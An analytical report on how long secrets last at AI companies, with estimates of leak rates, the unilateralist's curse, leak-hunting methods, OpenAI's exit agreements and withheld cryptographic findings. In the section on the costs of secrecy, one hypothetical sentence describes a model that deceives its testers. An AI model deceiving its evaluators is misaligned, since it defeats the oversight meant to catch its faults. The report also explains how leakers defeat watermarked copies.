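Luke Sernau's "no moat" memo allows a rough estimate of p for an AI company. It became public about a month after he posted it inside Google. The number of readers is unknown, but assume it was 3,000. Assume also, as Grimes did for his scandals, that the memo came out at its median time. Then p is 0.693/(3,000 × 1/12), or about 0.0028 a year, which means that about one reader in 360 would leak a document like this in a year.

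This figure is nearly 700 times Grimes's lowest. His formula can't produce an estimate for the memo, because a median of one month requires a hazard rate of 8.3 per year and the rate in his formula can't exceed one.

If only about 40 people had known about PRISM, its rate would have matched the memo's, so the gap doesn't show that Google's engineers are 700 times less discreet than the NSA's staff. The two secrets were also very different. Snowden faced criminal charges for exposing a classified program, while Sernau wrote his memo for colleagues to discuss, and it contained no new technical methods.

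At the memo's rate, a secret has a median of about 12.5 years if 20 people know it, 15 months if 200 do, and six and a half weeks if 2,000 do. These figures depend heavily on the assumed number of readers:

| Assumed readers of the memo | p per year | Median for 20 people | Median for 200 people | Median for 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0083 | 4.2 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.0028 | 12.5 years | 15 months | 6.5 weeks |
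| 10,000 | 0.00083 | 42 years | 4.2 years | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 0.00028 | 125 years | 12.5 years | 15 months |

Even if exactly 3,000 people read the memo, one leak can't determine p precisely. A rate of 0.0001 would have given the memo about a 2.5% chance of leaking within a month, while a rate of 0.015 would have given it about a 2.5% chance of staying secret that long. The leak's timing would be surprising at either rate but not implausible, even though the second rate is 150 times the first.

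The memo is also a biased choice, since it is famous only because it leaked. Demis Hassabis said that Google engineers often write such documents. Suppose there were 100 similar memos, each with 3,000 readers, and only Sernau's leaked in its first month. That would be one leak in 25,000 person-years, so p would be about 0.00004, roughly 70 times lower than the estimate from Sernau's memo alone. The median time to a leak for a secret known to 2,000 people would rise from six and a half weeks to almost nine years. So 0.0028 is probably too high for an ordinary internal document at Google.

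The memo's rate may be too low for some kinds of information. If about 1,200 people heard the news at OpenAI's July 2024 meeting and the median time to a leak was a week, p would be about 0.03, more than ten times the memo's rate. This estimate has the same bias and also relies on a guessed head count, but a higher rate is plausible because an employee can say in one sentence that a project is going well, perhaps without thinking of it as a leak. Passing on a long training recipe usually means copying files, which takes more effort and leaves more evidence. p is therefore likely to be higher for leaks about a project's existence than for leaks about its methods, even among the same people.

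### What the memo's rate would mean for an AI company

Suppose a company wants to keep a result secret for the six months before a launch. At the memo's rate, the chance of a leak is about 3% if 20 people know, 24% if 200 know and 94% if 2,000 know. To keep the risk below 5% for a year, the company could tell at most 18 people.

These percentages are only as reliable as p, but the company can compare two circles without knowing p. Reducing a circle from 2,000 people to 200 makes the median time before a leak ten times longer whether p is 0.03 or 0.00004, as long as the people who remain are as likely to leak as the people removed. The company can't assume this, since some people are more likely to leak than others and people may pass the secret on.

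A company with many secrets can expect frequent leaks, even if only a few people know each one. If it has 50 secrets and 20 people know each one, each secret has a median lifetime of 12.5 years at the memo's rate. But the hazard rates add up to 50 × 20 × 0.0028, or nearly three leaks a year. Reporters could have a new story about the company every few months, even though any particular secret would have about a 95% chance of lasting the year.

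## What do head counts miss, and how fast have real secrets spread?

The basic formula for a secret's lifetime assumes that the people who know the secret are identical, all learned it on the first day, and decide independently whether to talk. None of these assumptions is true of a real circle. The examples below relax them one at a time, starting from the rate estimated from Google's "no moat" memo, 0.0028 leaks per person per year. At that rate, a fixed circle of 20 people has a median time to disclosure of about 12.4 years.

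### If a few people do most of the leaking

Suppose one person in 100 is a likely leaker and the other 99 never talk. A circle of 20 people picked at random has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of including at least one likely leaker. For a circle of 200, the chance is 87%.

To keep the average at 0.0028, each likely leaker needs a rate of 0.28 a year. In the first year, 20 people have about a 5% chance of a leak either way. Over ten years, the basic formula gives a 43% chance, compared with 17% for the unequal circle. The unequal circle's chance can never rise above 18%, because 82% of such circles contain nobody who would talk. Since the chance never reaches 50%, such a circle has no median time to disclosure.

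In the unequal circle, a secret that has lasted ten years is safer than a new one, because a likely leaker would probably have talked by then. The chance of a leak is 4.8% in the first year and only 0.3% in the eleventh, whereas under the basic formula it stays the same every year. A company could therefore reduce its risk more by leaving out one likely leaker than by halving the circle, but the research on whistleblowers suggests it would struggle to identify that person in advance.

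### If the circle changes

Members of a circle often have good reasons to bring in someone else, such as a colleague who can check a result. Suppose a circle of 20 grows continuously at a rate of 1 a year, meaning that each member adds people at an average pace of one a year and the newcomers do the same. The circle reaches about 54 people after one year and 148 after two. By year t, its members have built up 20(e^t − 1) person-years, so the median is the time at which:

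0.0028 × 20(e^t − 1) = 0.693

This gives a median of about 2.6 years instead of 12.4, and by then about 268 people know the secret. Discretion helps much less when the circle is growing. Halving p doubles the median for a fixed circle but adds only about eight months for this one, while halving the growth rate adds 16 months.

If members share the secret without permission, they are already leaking it each time they tell someone new, though perhaps nobody outside the company notices. The same arithmetic then gives the time until somebody tells a reporter or a rival.

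Staff turnover increases the number of people who know a secret more slowly. Suppose 20 people work on a project, and each year a quarter of them leave and the company replaces them. The team stays the same size, but five more people know the secret every year. The median falls to 6.7 years, or 5.3 if former employees are twice as likely to leak as current ones. They may well be, since the company can no longer fire them and they may be working for a competitor.

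Shared grievances make leaks cluster. Suppose p is 0.0208 in one crisis year out of every ten and 0.0008 in the other years, so the average is still 0.0028. A company with 50 secrets, each known to 20 people, would usually lose at most one secret in a calm year but would lose about 17 in a crisis year.

Strict secrecy might itself add to such a grievance. Michael Slepian, a psychologist who studies secrecy at Columbia Business School, says that to some employees "even necessary secrets can feel like a betrayal". His research with two colleagues suggests that those employees may put less effort into their work and be less likely to speak up about problems, but it does not show that they leak more.

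The table compares the medians when the average rate starts at 0.0028.

| Assumption | 20 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 12.4 years | 15 months |
| One person in 100 does all the leaking | None: most circles never leak | 18 months |
| The circle grows at a rate of 1 a year | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| A quarter of the staff leave each year and the company replaces them | 6.7 years | 13 months |
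| One year in ten is a crisis | 14 years | 2.6 years |

Growth and turnover in the circle of people who know a secret shorten its life most when the circle is small, because a large circle's secret usually leaks before many newcomers arrive. A company that restricts a secret to 20 people and then stops checking who has access could lose most of the benefit. When leaks cluster, a single secret lasts longer, especially in a large circle, because the company loses the secret only once even if five people leak it in the same bad year.

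### When one person's judgement is enough

A secret can also come out when almost everyone who knows it believes it shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

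The unilateralist's curse arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on their own imperfect judgement of whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, the group avoids it only if every member recognises the harm. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, even when everyone is careful and unselfish.

If each of N people has a chance q of wrongly thinking that a harmful disclosure would do good, the chance that at least one thinks so is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Suppose 20 researchers know that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, and publishing the details would do more harm than good. If each has a 5% chance of misjudging this, there is a 64% chance that somebody discloses the details, although on average only one of the 20 favours it.

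The formula resembles the one for leaks over time, but q is a chance per decision, not per year. Much of the risk may therefore come soon after an alarming result, when people are making up their minds about it.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the step has a true value of −1 and each person's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of estimating a positive value, and in a group of only four, the chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about even. A larger group's average estimate would be more accurate, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it would be further from the truth.

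Both calculations assume that people make mistakes independently, but colleagues who read the same test report and discuss it will often make the same mistake. If all 20 researchers always agreed, the chance of a harmful disclosure would be 5%, the same as for one person. For a real team, the chance is presumably between 5% and 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is fairly easy among people who already know the secret, but talking to experts at another company might itself leak it.

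Someone can also discount their own judgement without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than their estimate, because the winner has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, a researcher could ask why none of the other 19 has published. In a model where the true values vary as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four.

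The remaining approach lets people keep their opinions but leaves the decision to the group, by following an existing rule, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. If 20 researchers judged independently and each had a 5% chance of error, a majority would favour the harmful disclosure less than one time in a billion. Much weaker rules also help. Requiring a researcher to get one colleague's agreement would cut the chance of disclosure from 64% to 26%, and requiring two would cut it to 8%. A newspaper that insists on a second source has a similar effect, because another insider has to be willing to talk, but no such check applies to someone who posts a file on Discord.

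But staying silent can also be a mistake. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with access to the study presumably opposed leaking it, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and admit that following their principle throughout history might not have done more good than harm. They suggest that such a vote could include outsiders, and that people may be more likely to remember lone dissenters who were right than those who were wrong.

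*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that loyalty, lawsuits and lost promotions already discourage people from acting alone, so a rule of conformity would usually make things worse. A reader added that the model assumes everyone is judging the common good, whereas many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The same problem arises at AI companies, where researchers who own company shares have a financial reason to vote for secrecy.

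Letting fewer people know a secret reduces harmful disclosures but also useful ones. Suppose a disclosure would prevent a disaster, and each person who knows has a 10% chance of speaking up. The chance that nobody speaks up is 12% if 20 people know and 73% if only three do.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. A chemist can safely pass on a promising molecule that might have side effects, because years of later tests will probably catch them. He thinks the curse matters most where no such checks exist, and gives future AI as an example. Telling a regulator about a dangerous model is more like the chemist's case than posting about it publicly is, because the regulator can investigate before acting and a public post can't be taken back.

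### How soon rivals learn of industrial research

None of these models estimates p or how quickly secrets spread in practice. The economist Edwin Mansfield considered his 1985 survey of 100 American firms the first systematic study of how fast technological information leaks to rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

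An average of 12 to 18 months corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 0.67 to 1 per year. At the Google memo's rate, a circle of roughly 240 to 360 people would produce that hazard rate. That size is plausible for a large industrial project, but it doesn't confirm the memo's rate, because the projects could have had far fewer or far more people.

Rivals took at least as long to learn of a firm's decision to develop a product as to learn the technical details, even though someone can reveal a decision in a sentence. The two periods probably start at different times, the first when the firm decides to develop the product and the second when the product exists. Customers and competitors can also examine a product once it is on sale.

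Mansfield measured when rivals knew something, which is what an AI company cares about. But rivals can learn without a leak, so his figures don't directly measure how well employees keep secrets. A company that sells access to a model through an API gives rivals less to examine than a manufacturer does, but AI moves faster than most industries did in 1985. DeepSeek, for example, matched o1 within 130 days, apparently without a leak. It is therefore reasonable to plan on a valuable method staying secret for a year, though some will stay secret for only months.

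Researchers may take much longer to build on an idea than to learn about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of American companies and universities, used citations to scientific papers to measure how ideas spread. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. This work was already public, so the delay was the time other people needed to find it, use it and publish something of their own. AI researchers usually publish faster, but a company that loses a secret may still have some time before a rival can use it.

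### How often people pass on a friend's secret

Psychologists have measured leaks by individuals more directly, though not at work. Salerno and Slepian (2022), in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, gave 150 people a list of 20 kinds of behavior, including theft, infidelity and planning a surprise. For each one, participants reported whether they had learned that someone they knew had secretly done it, and whether they had told anybody. Together they knew 2,064 secrets and had revealed 620 of them, or 30%.

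A second group of 152 people answered the same questions about secrets that someone had confided to them directly. They had passed on 475 of the 1,843 secrets, or 26%. The share passed on ranged from 13% for habits and addictions not involving drugs to 32% for hurting another person. Each participant could count a kind of secret only once, so someone who had heard about three different thefts reported one.

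Participants could have known a secret for a week or for decades, so these percentages are not yearly rates. If they had known the confided secrets for ten years on average, 26% would correspond to a rate of about 0.03 a year, or about 0.06 if the average was five years. Both are at least ten times the memo's rate, but "revealing" a secret in these studies could mean telling one trusted person who never repeated it. A company would rarely find out about such a disclosure.

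Salerno and Slepian also tested whether people are more likely to reveal behavior they consider immoral. In an imagined case, 34% said they would reveal a friend's secret if it was morally wrong, compared with 14% if it wasn't. The evidence from real secrets was weaker. In the first group, each extra point on a ten-point scale of wrongness raised the odds of revealing a secret by about 9%. Among confided secrets there was no clear overall link, perhaps because being trusted with a serious secret also makes people feel more loyal. These findings tentatively suggest that an alarming safety test a company hides may be more likely to leak than a hidden training recipe, even if the same people know both.

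Secrets at work differ from friends' secrets in ways that probably lower the rate at which they leak. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024), in *Secrets at work*, point out that the employer imposes the secrecy and that someone who breaks it can lose their job or face prosecution, but also that rules imposed from outside can provoke resistance. Their studies, with 12,211 participants, found that keeping a secret for an employer made people feel isolated but also gave them a sense of status. An employee who enjoys that status might be tempted to hint at the secret, though the studies did not test this.

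In the same research, Columbia Business School reports, 93% of workers had at some point kept a significant secret for an organisation. Even so, *Revealing secrets* (Nguyen and Slepian, 2022) listed as an open question whether asking someone to keep a secret works. The review also found that people are more likely to pass a secret to someone they feel close to. If that holds at work, a researcher's friends at other AI companies are a bigger risk than strangers who ask questions.

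### How often government secrets leak

When a US agency thinks someone has illegally disclosed classified information, it can send the Justice Department a notice called a crimes report. In 2000 Attorney General Janet Reno testified that the department had been receiving roughly 50 a year about leaks to the media, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. The federation later published the department's own counts, which ranged from 18 to 55 a year between 2009 and 2015. The number was 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018. The Intercept (2021) reported 71 for 2019, and a Justice Department letter gives 55 for 2020.

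If about four million people had security clearances, 50 reports a year would mean one for every 80,000 people, or a rate of about 0.0000125. That is three times Grimes's lowest estimate but less than 1/200 of the memo's rate. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because agencies can report only the leaks they notice. The Intercept notes that very few reports lead to a suspect.

The change over time is more useful than the rate. Reports rose from 18 in 2015 to 120 in 2017, and the number of people with clearances cannot have risen nearly as much. A change of president may have given many officials a reason to leak at the same time, which would fit the model of shared grievances. But Jeff Sessions, then the attorney general, was publicly promising to stop a "staggering number of leaks", so agencies may also have reported a larger share of them. The counts can't separate the two explanations.

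The Manhattan Project is a closer match to a technical project at an AI company. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the project's official history recorded more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who weren't allowed to have it. Most seem to have been accidental. Agents also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says that the leak cases date from after September 1943 and that officials disciplined people for more than 1,200 violations of the rules for classified material.

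If the Manhattan Project had an average of 100,000 workers over two years, 1,500 leaks would mean 0.0075 leaks per worker per year, or one a year for every 133 workers. This is nearly three times the memo's rate and about 1,800 times Grimes's lowest. Yet the public did not learn what the project was for until the United States used the bomb in August 1945. One press report correctly named a secret city and its location, named Robert Oppenheimer as the director and mentioned explosives. The report did not expose the project, partly because wartime censors could limit how far such a story spread.

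The record shows that a large secret can stay secret despite many small leaks if each reveals only a fragment. An AI company should expect a similar amount of loose talk but has fewer ways to contain it. It has no censors, its staff can change jobs freely, and a fragment posted online can reach every competitor within hours. One fragment may also be enough to reveal a very compact method.

### The leaks that nobody counts

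The 1,500 recorded cases included a great many careless remarks but not the worst leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb's design, was secretly passing it to the Soviet Union, and the authorities did not identify him until years after the war. A page of the official history, released later, gave what the Federation of American Scientists called a flattering view of the project's counterintelligence work.

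Any estimate based on known leaks has this problem and can be too high or too low. Suppose there are 100 secrets, each known to 200 people. In one year, ten leak to the press, 30 leak quietly to rivals and 60 stay secret. If the leaks happen halfway through the year on average, the true rate is 40 leaks in 16,000 person-years, or 0.0025 per person-year. An outsider who has heard only of the ten public cases would calculate 0.01, four times the true rate, because the secrets that lasted are missing. The company knows about all 100 secrets but thinks 90 are safe, so it would calculate about 0.0005, a fifth of the true rate.

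The public almost didn't learn of a serious theft at OpenAI. Early in 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report that revealed the incident, says the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The report relied on two unnamed people who knew about the break-in.

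OpenAI's executives told the staff about the break-in at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, since they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI later said it had also told its board and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). Fortune (2024) reported that the break-in led Leopold Aschenbrenner to send his memo to the board.

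The break-in was a theft, but news of it was a secret that OpenAI's staff shared for about 15 months, until the Times reported it in July 2024. If an average of 600 people knew, and the secret came out at its median time, p would be about 0.0009, a third of the memo's rate. This estimate has the same bias as others based on known leaks. The secret may also have lasted less than 15 months, since Aschenbrenner alluded to the break-in on a podcast in June 2024, and other employees may have told friends much earlier.

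A list of security incidents at AI companies compiled in early 2024 would have omitted this one, and there is no way to know how many others are still missing. No one outside the company knows whether the hacker sold or shared the stolen material.

Delays like this also make recent years look safer than they were. If half of all such incidents become public within 15 months, and the rest follow at the same steady rate, the public knows about fewer than a quarter of the past year's incidents.

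## How do AI companies try to prevent leaks, and what does it cost?

AI companies try to prevent leaks by limiting information to people who need it, and by discouraging those people from passing it on through searches for leakers, marked copies, confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal. Outsiders have little evidence of how well any of this works, since they can't observe the leaks it prevents. The drawbacks are somewhat easier to see, and OpenAI's exit agreements did the company more harm than most leaks have.

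### Telling fewer people

OpenAI's "tents", the small groups allowed to know about a project, restricted what staff could discuss in the office. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on o1, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing the project in a shared space. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". These details come from unnamed people, but they fit Calvin French-Owen's description of layered permissions in Slack.

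The Strawberry reports are weak evidence that the tent worked. They revealed the project but not its training method, though someone could have taken the method to a rival without the press finding out.

Need-to-know access also limits accidental leaks, because employees can't paste a recipe they don't have into the wrong channel. It doesn't prevent leaks by the people who do have access.

### Searching for the source

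After a leak, the company can check who opened the document. If a tenth of a company's 3,000 staff opened a leaked file, there are 300 suspects. If the same person leaks three files, each opened by an independent random tenth of the staff, only about three innocent people will have opened all three by chance (3,000 × 0.1³). Real logs are much less decisive, because people on the same team open the same files, and an employee who heard the information from a colleague may not appear in any log.

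OpenAI has reportedly automated part of its search for the sources of leaks. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the company's security staff feed news articles into a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and messages. The tool then suggests which files or channels contained the information and who could read them. The report did not establish that the tool had caught anyone.

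In February 2025, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information, following an investigation, and expected to dismiss more. Such investigations can identify people the company believes are leakers, but it is unclear whether they deter others. Weeks earlier, Meta had sent staff a memo warning them against leaking, which was itself leaked to the press.

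Marked copies can narrow a search much faster. A company can, for example, vary the number of spaces after each sentence, with one space standing for 0 and two for 1. Twelve sentences give 2¹², or 4,096, different versions, enough for every employee in a company of 3,000. If a newspaper reproduces a passage with only five of the marked gaps, about 94 employees remain as suspects.

Leakers have several ways around this. Retyping the text removes the spacing pattern, and describing the document from memory removes any other marks. Two employees can also compare their copies. On average, six of the twelve gaps will differ, and they can set those however they like. The other six, which they can't detect, will match about 47 other people's copies as well as their own, and with bad luck the altered version will point to one particular colleague.

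The best-known example comes from the carmaker Tesla, and accounts of it conflict. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in 2022 that Tesla had identified a leaker in 2008 using an email coded with single and double spaces. Press accounts from the period describe a similar trap that failed because the company's lawyer forwarded his copy to everybody, which gave them all a safe version to leak. These may have been two different emails. Among AI companies, Mistral said its leaked model carried a watermark, but did not say whether the watermark led it to the employee responsible.

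Marks therefore work best on material that a leaker must copy exactly, such as code, model weights or a file too long to retype, and are nearly useless when an insider simply tells someone about the material.

### Reviewing papers before publication

A company's own researchers can also reveal a method by publishing it. A review before publication can catch a paper that reveals more than its authors realised, and it lets managers decide what the company should reveal.

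Google DeepMind tightened its review of research papers, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report based on accounts from seven current and former research scientists. The newspaper described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. It also reported that the company had become more reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look bad beside competitors'. Google DeepMind said publicly that it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish.

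Accounts from seven people are enough to make the change credible, though some of them had left the company and might have had reasons to describe it harshly. There is no public count of the papers the review stopped or the secrets it protected. A six-month delay is long compared with the lead closed models have had over open ones in recent years, so it could be valuable if competitors don't find the same idea first.

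Strict publication review can undermine secrecy if it makes researchers leave, because they take what they know to their next employer. Researchers build careers on publications, and one former DeepMind scientist told the newspaper that being unable to publish ends a research career.

A company's review committee can hold back research to prevent competitive harm or to avoid embarrassment. An embargo on a training method protects something a rival could use, while withholding an unflattering comparison mostly keeps customers and safety researchers from learning about a weakness. The committee can do either without telling the author which reason applies.

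### Contracts and dismissal

Nearly every technology company makes its employees sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement lets the company sue an employee who leaks, but it can't make the leaked information secret again. Firing the employee is quicker than suing and requires much less proof.

Judging by OpenAI's record, firing people doesn't stop leaks to the press. The company fired two researchers in the spring of 2024, and the Strawberry reports followed that July. It fired three more in 2026, and within two months Axios published its story on unreleased models. There might have been more leaks without the firings. But people who talk to reporters anonymously are counting on not being found, and punishing people who worked openly with outside experts doesn't make them much more likely to be found.

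### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI had a far stronger threat for people who were leaving. On 17 May the American news site Vox reported that the company's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (passage reproduced in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

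Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have", according to Gizmodo. In a message to staff that also leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published some of the hundreds of pages of documents it had received, which made those explanations harder to accept. In two cases it reviewed, the exit offer expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk losing valuable equity. Hasnain, a blogger who quoted the article at length, highlighted a letter Kwon himself had signed, which told departing employees that to keep their vested units they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days".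 A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue, but the document OpenAI presented was much longer and included the ban on criticism.

Business Insider reported that Altman signed papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that held the employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI its power over the equity. Altman therefore approved documents containing the provision, but he may not have known about it, because chief executives sign many things they haven't read closely. Kwon would have a harder time claiming he didn't know, because the letter he signed was short and stated the threat plainly.

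OpenAI gave way on 23 May, writing to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. OpenAI also said it would drop the ban from its standard exit papers. Outsiders can't check how many people remained bound, since anyone still under the original terms would break them by saying so.

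That July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected reports to regulators.

OpenAI is not known to have carried out the threat. The provision lasted about five years before the public heard of it, which suggests that it kept people quiet. But it was a poor way to prevent leaks, because it banned even criticism based entirely on public information, and ordinary confidentiality agreements already covered secrets.

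The agreement also gave former employees a strong reason to leak instead of speaking openly. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in equity. If she criticises the company under her own name, she risks all of it. If she talks to a reporter anonymously and has a 5% chance of being caught, her expected loss is $100,000. The agreement also didn't bind people who refused to sign it, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, whose refusal helped make the arrangement public.

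### What secrecy costs

An early example of how secrecy can slow research comes from the Manhattan Project. In *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman described a team of young technicians who ran calculating machines for the project. The Army had not told them what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the project to them, they finished nine in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. They also began inventing better methods and working nights without supervision.

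Explaining the purpose probably didn't cause all of the improvement. The team had also gained practice and learned to run several problems at once, and Feynman, who had led the group, was telling the story thirty years later and may have embellished it. Still, some of the new methods came from people who could not have thought of them before they knew what they were trying to do.

The same lecture has a more worrying example. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not know that too much of their material in one place could start a nuclear reaction, and a visiting physicist found them storing it dangerously. The Army at first did not want to tell them. The scientists at Los Alamos insisted that the plant couldn't be safe unless the people running it understood the danger.

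Something similar could easily happen at an AI company. A team adapting a model for customers may not know that another team has seen it deceive its testers, and so may remove a check that looks pointless. Nobody has published a case of exactly this kind, but that could be because such cases are rare or because companies keep them secret.

Duplicated work is better documented, but its cause is less clear. French-Owen recalled that three or four separate prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. He attributed this to a culture in which people start building without asking permission. Secrecy would make such overlaps harder to notice, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused them. Duplication isn't always wasteful, since two teams that don't know about each other may try different approaches.

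How much leak prevention harms safety work depends on what employees think will get them dismissed. Outside evaluators such as METR have to ask questions that nobody planned for. For example, the engineer who runs a logging system can probably explain a gap in a log in a minute. But an engineer who has just watched colleagues lose their jobs over conversations with METR, as happened in 2026, may ask a lawyer first or give the shortest true answer. The evaluator will then understand less and may not realise it.

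OpenAI defended those dismissals as a response to a breach of trust. A company that lets outsiders read the records of its worst failure does need some confidence that they and its own staff will keep to the agreed limits. If it expects every document to leak to the press, it will share fewer, and no law currently requires it to give METR the kind of access it did.

But the argument holds only if staff can tell where the limits are, and the dismissed researchers said they couldn't. The company could easily write a list of what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission. This would protect legitimate secrets better than fear does, because frightened people also stop reporting their own mistakes.

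### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to keep a much more dangerous kind of discovery secret, weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Encryption relies on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve without a key.

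On 2 December the National Security Agency and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. They did not name the companies or the systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day the Financial Times connected the warning to OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). On 5 December both companies published a joint statement confirming this (Anthropic, 2026).

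The joint statement was an authorised disclosure. The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The newspaper's story two days earlier may have come from an existence leak, or an official or a company may have approved it.

The short list of those confirmed to know about the discovery includes an unknown number of people at the two companies, the US government, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called the discovery new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms. It isn't clear whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves.

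Axios reported much more on 6 December, with less support. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that private talks had begun in the summer. By his account, the companies had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and Google had reported similar progress "to a lesser extent". The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration had asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei didn't know whether all of them had.

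He cited no documents and did not describe his sources, even in general terms. The Next Web repeated the story but said it had not verified it (Constantin, 2026, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*). Two days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial doesn't quite contradict VandeHei, who had attributed the request to the whole administration. The claim about a pause is best treated as unconfirmed.

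If VandeHei's dates are right, people at two or three companies and at least two government bodies kept the secret for several months. A few dozen people could do that without being unusually discreet, and nobody has said how many knew. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate a leak rate.

Before the official warnings, there were hints on social media. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* described vague posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen findings. The posts seem to have concerned a different result, about the lattice problems behind some newer encryption standards, which Anthropic published on 30 November. If so, they show that fragments of a result can get out early even when a company is about to publish it.

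Anthropic treated the lattice result differently from the withheld ones. It showed the work to a group of outside cryptographers and the government, then published it for others to check. In July it had also published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which detailed attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company seems to publish methods that can't yet hurt anyone and hold back those that might.

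Both companies say they have restricted access and tightened security around their most capable models to protect the withheld findings. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards matter because a model that found a weakness once can presumably find it again, so restricting access to the written proof achieves little if an employee can ask the model for another.

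Withholding the details makes it harder for everyone else to protect their data. An administrator who doesn't know which algorithms are affected can't repair the worst systems first and has to replace all the old encryption as fast as possible. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so any delay between the discovery and the warning gave them more data that they may eventually be able to decrypt. Publishing the methods at once would have been worse, since attackers could have used them before anyone had time to switch. It is harder to argue against an earlier warning that left out the methods, though rivals would have learned sooner that there was something to find.

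Secrecy may not gain much time, because two companies had already found weaknesses separately. Suppose a secret leaks at a rate of 0.1 a year and another laboratory finds the same thing at a rate of 1 a year. The combined rate of 1.1 a year gives the secret a median life of 7.6 months. Preventing every leak would extend that to only 8.3 months. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.
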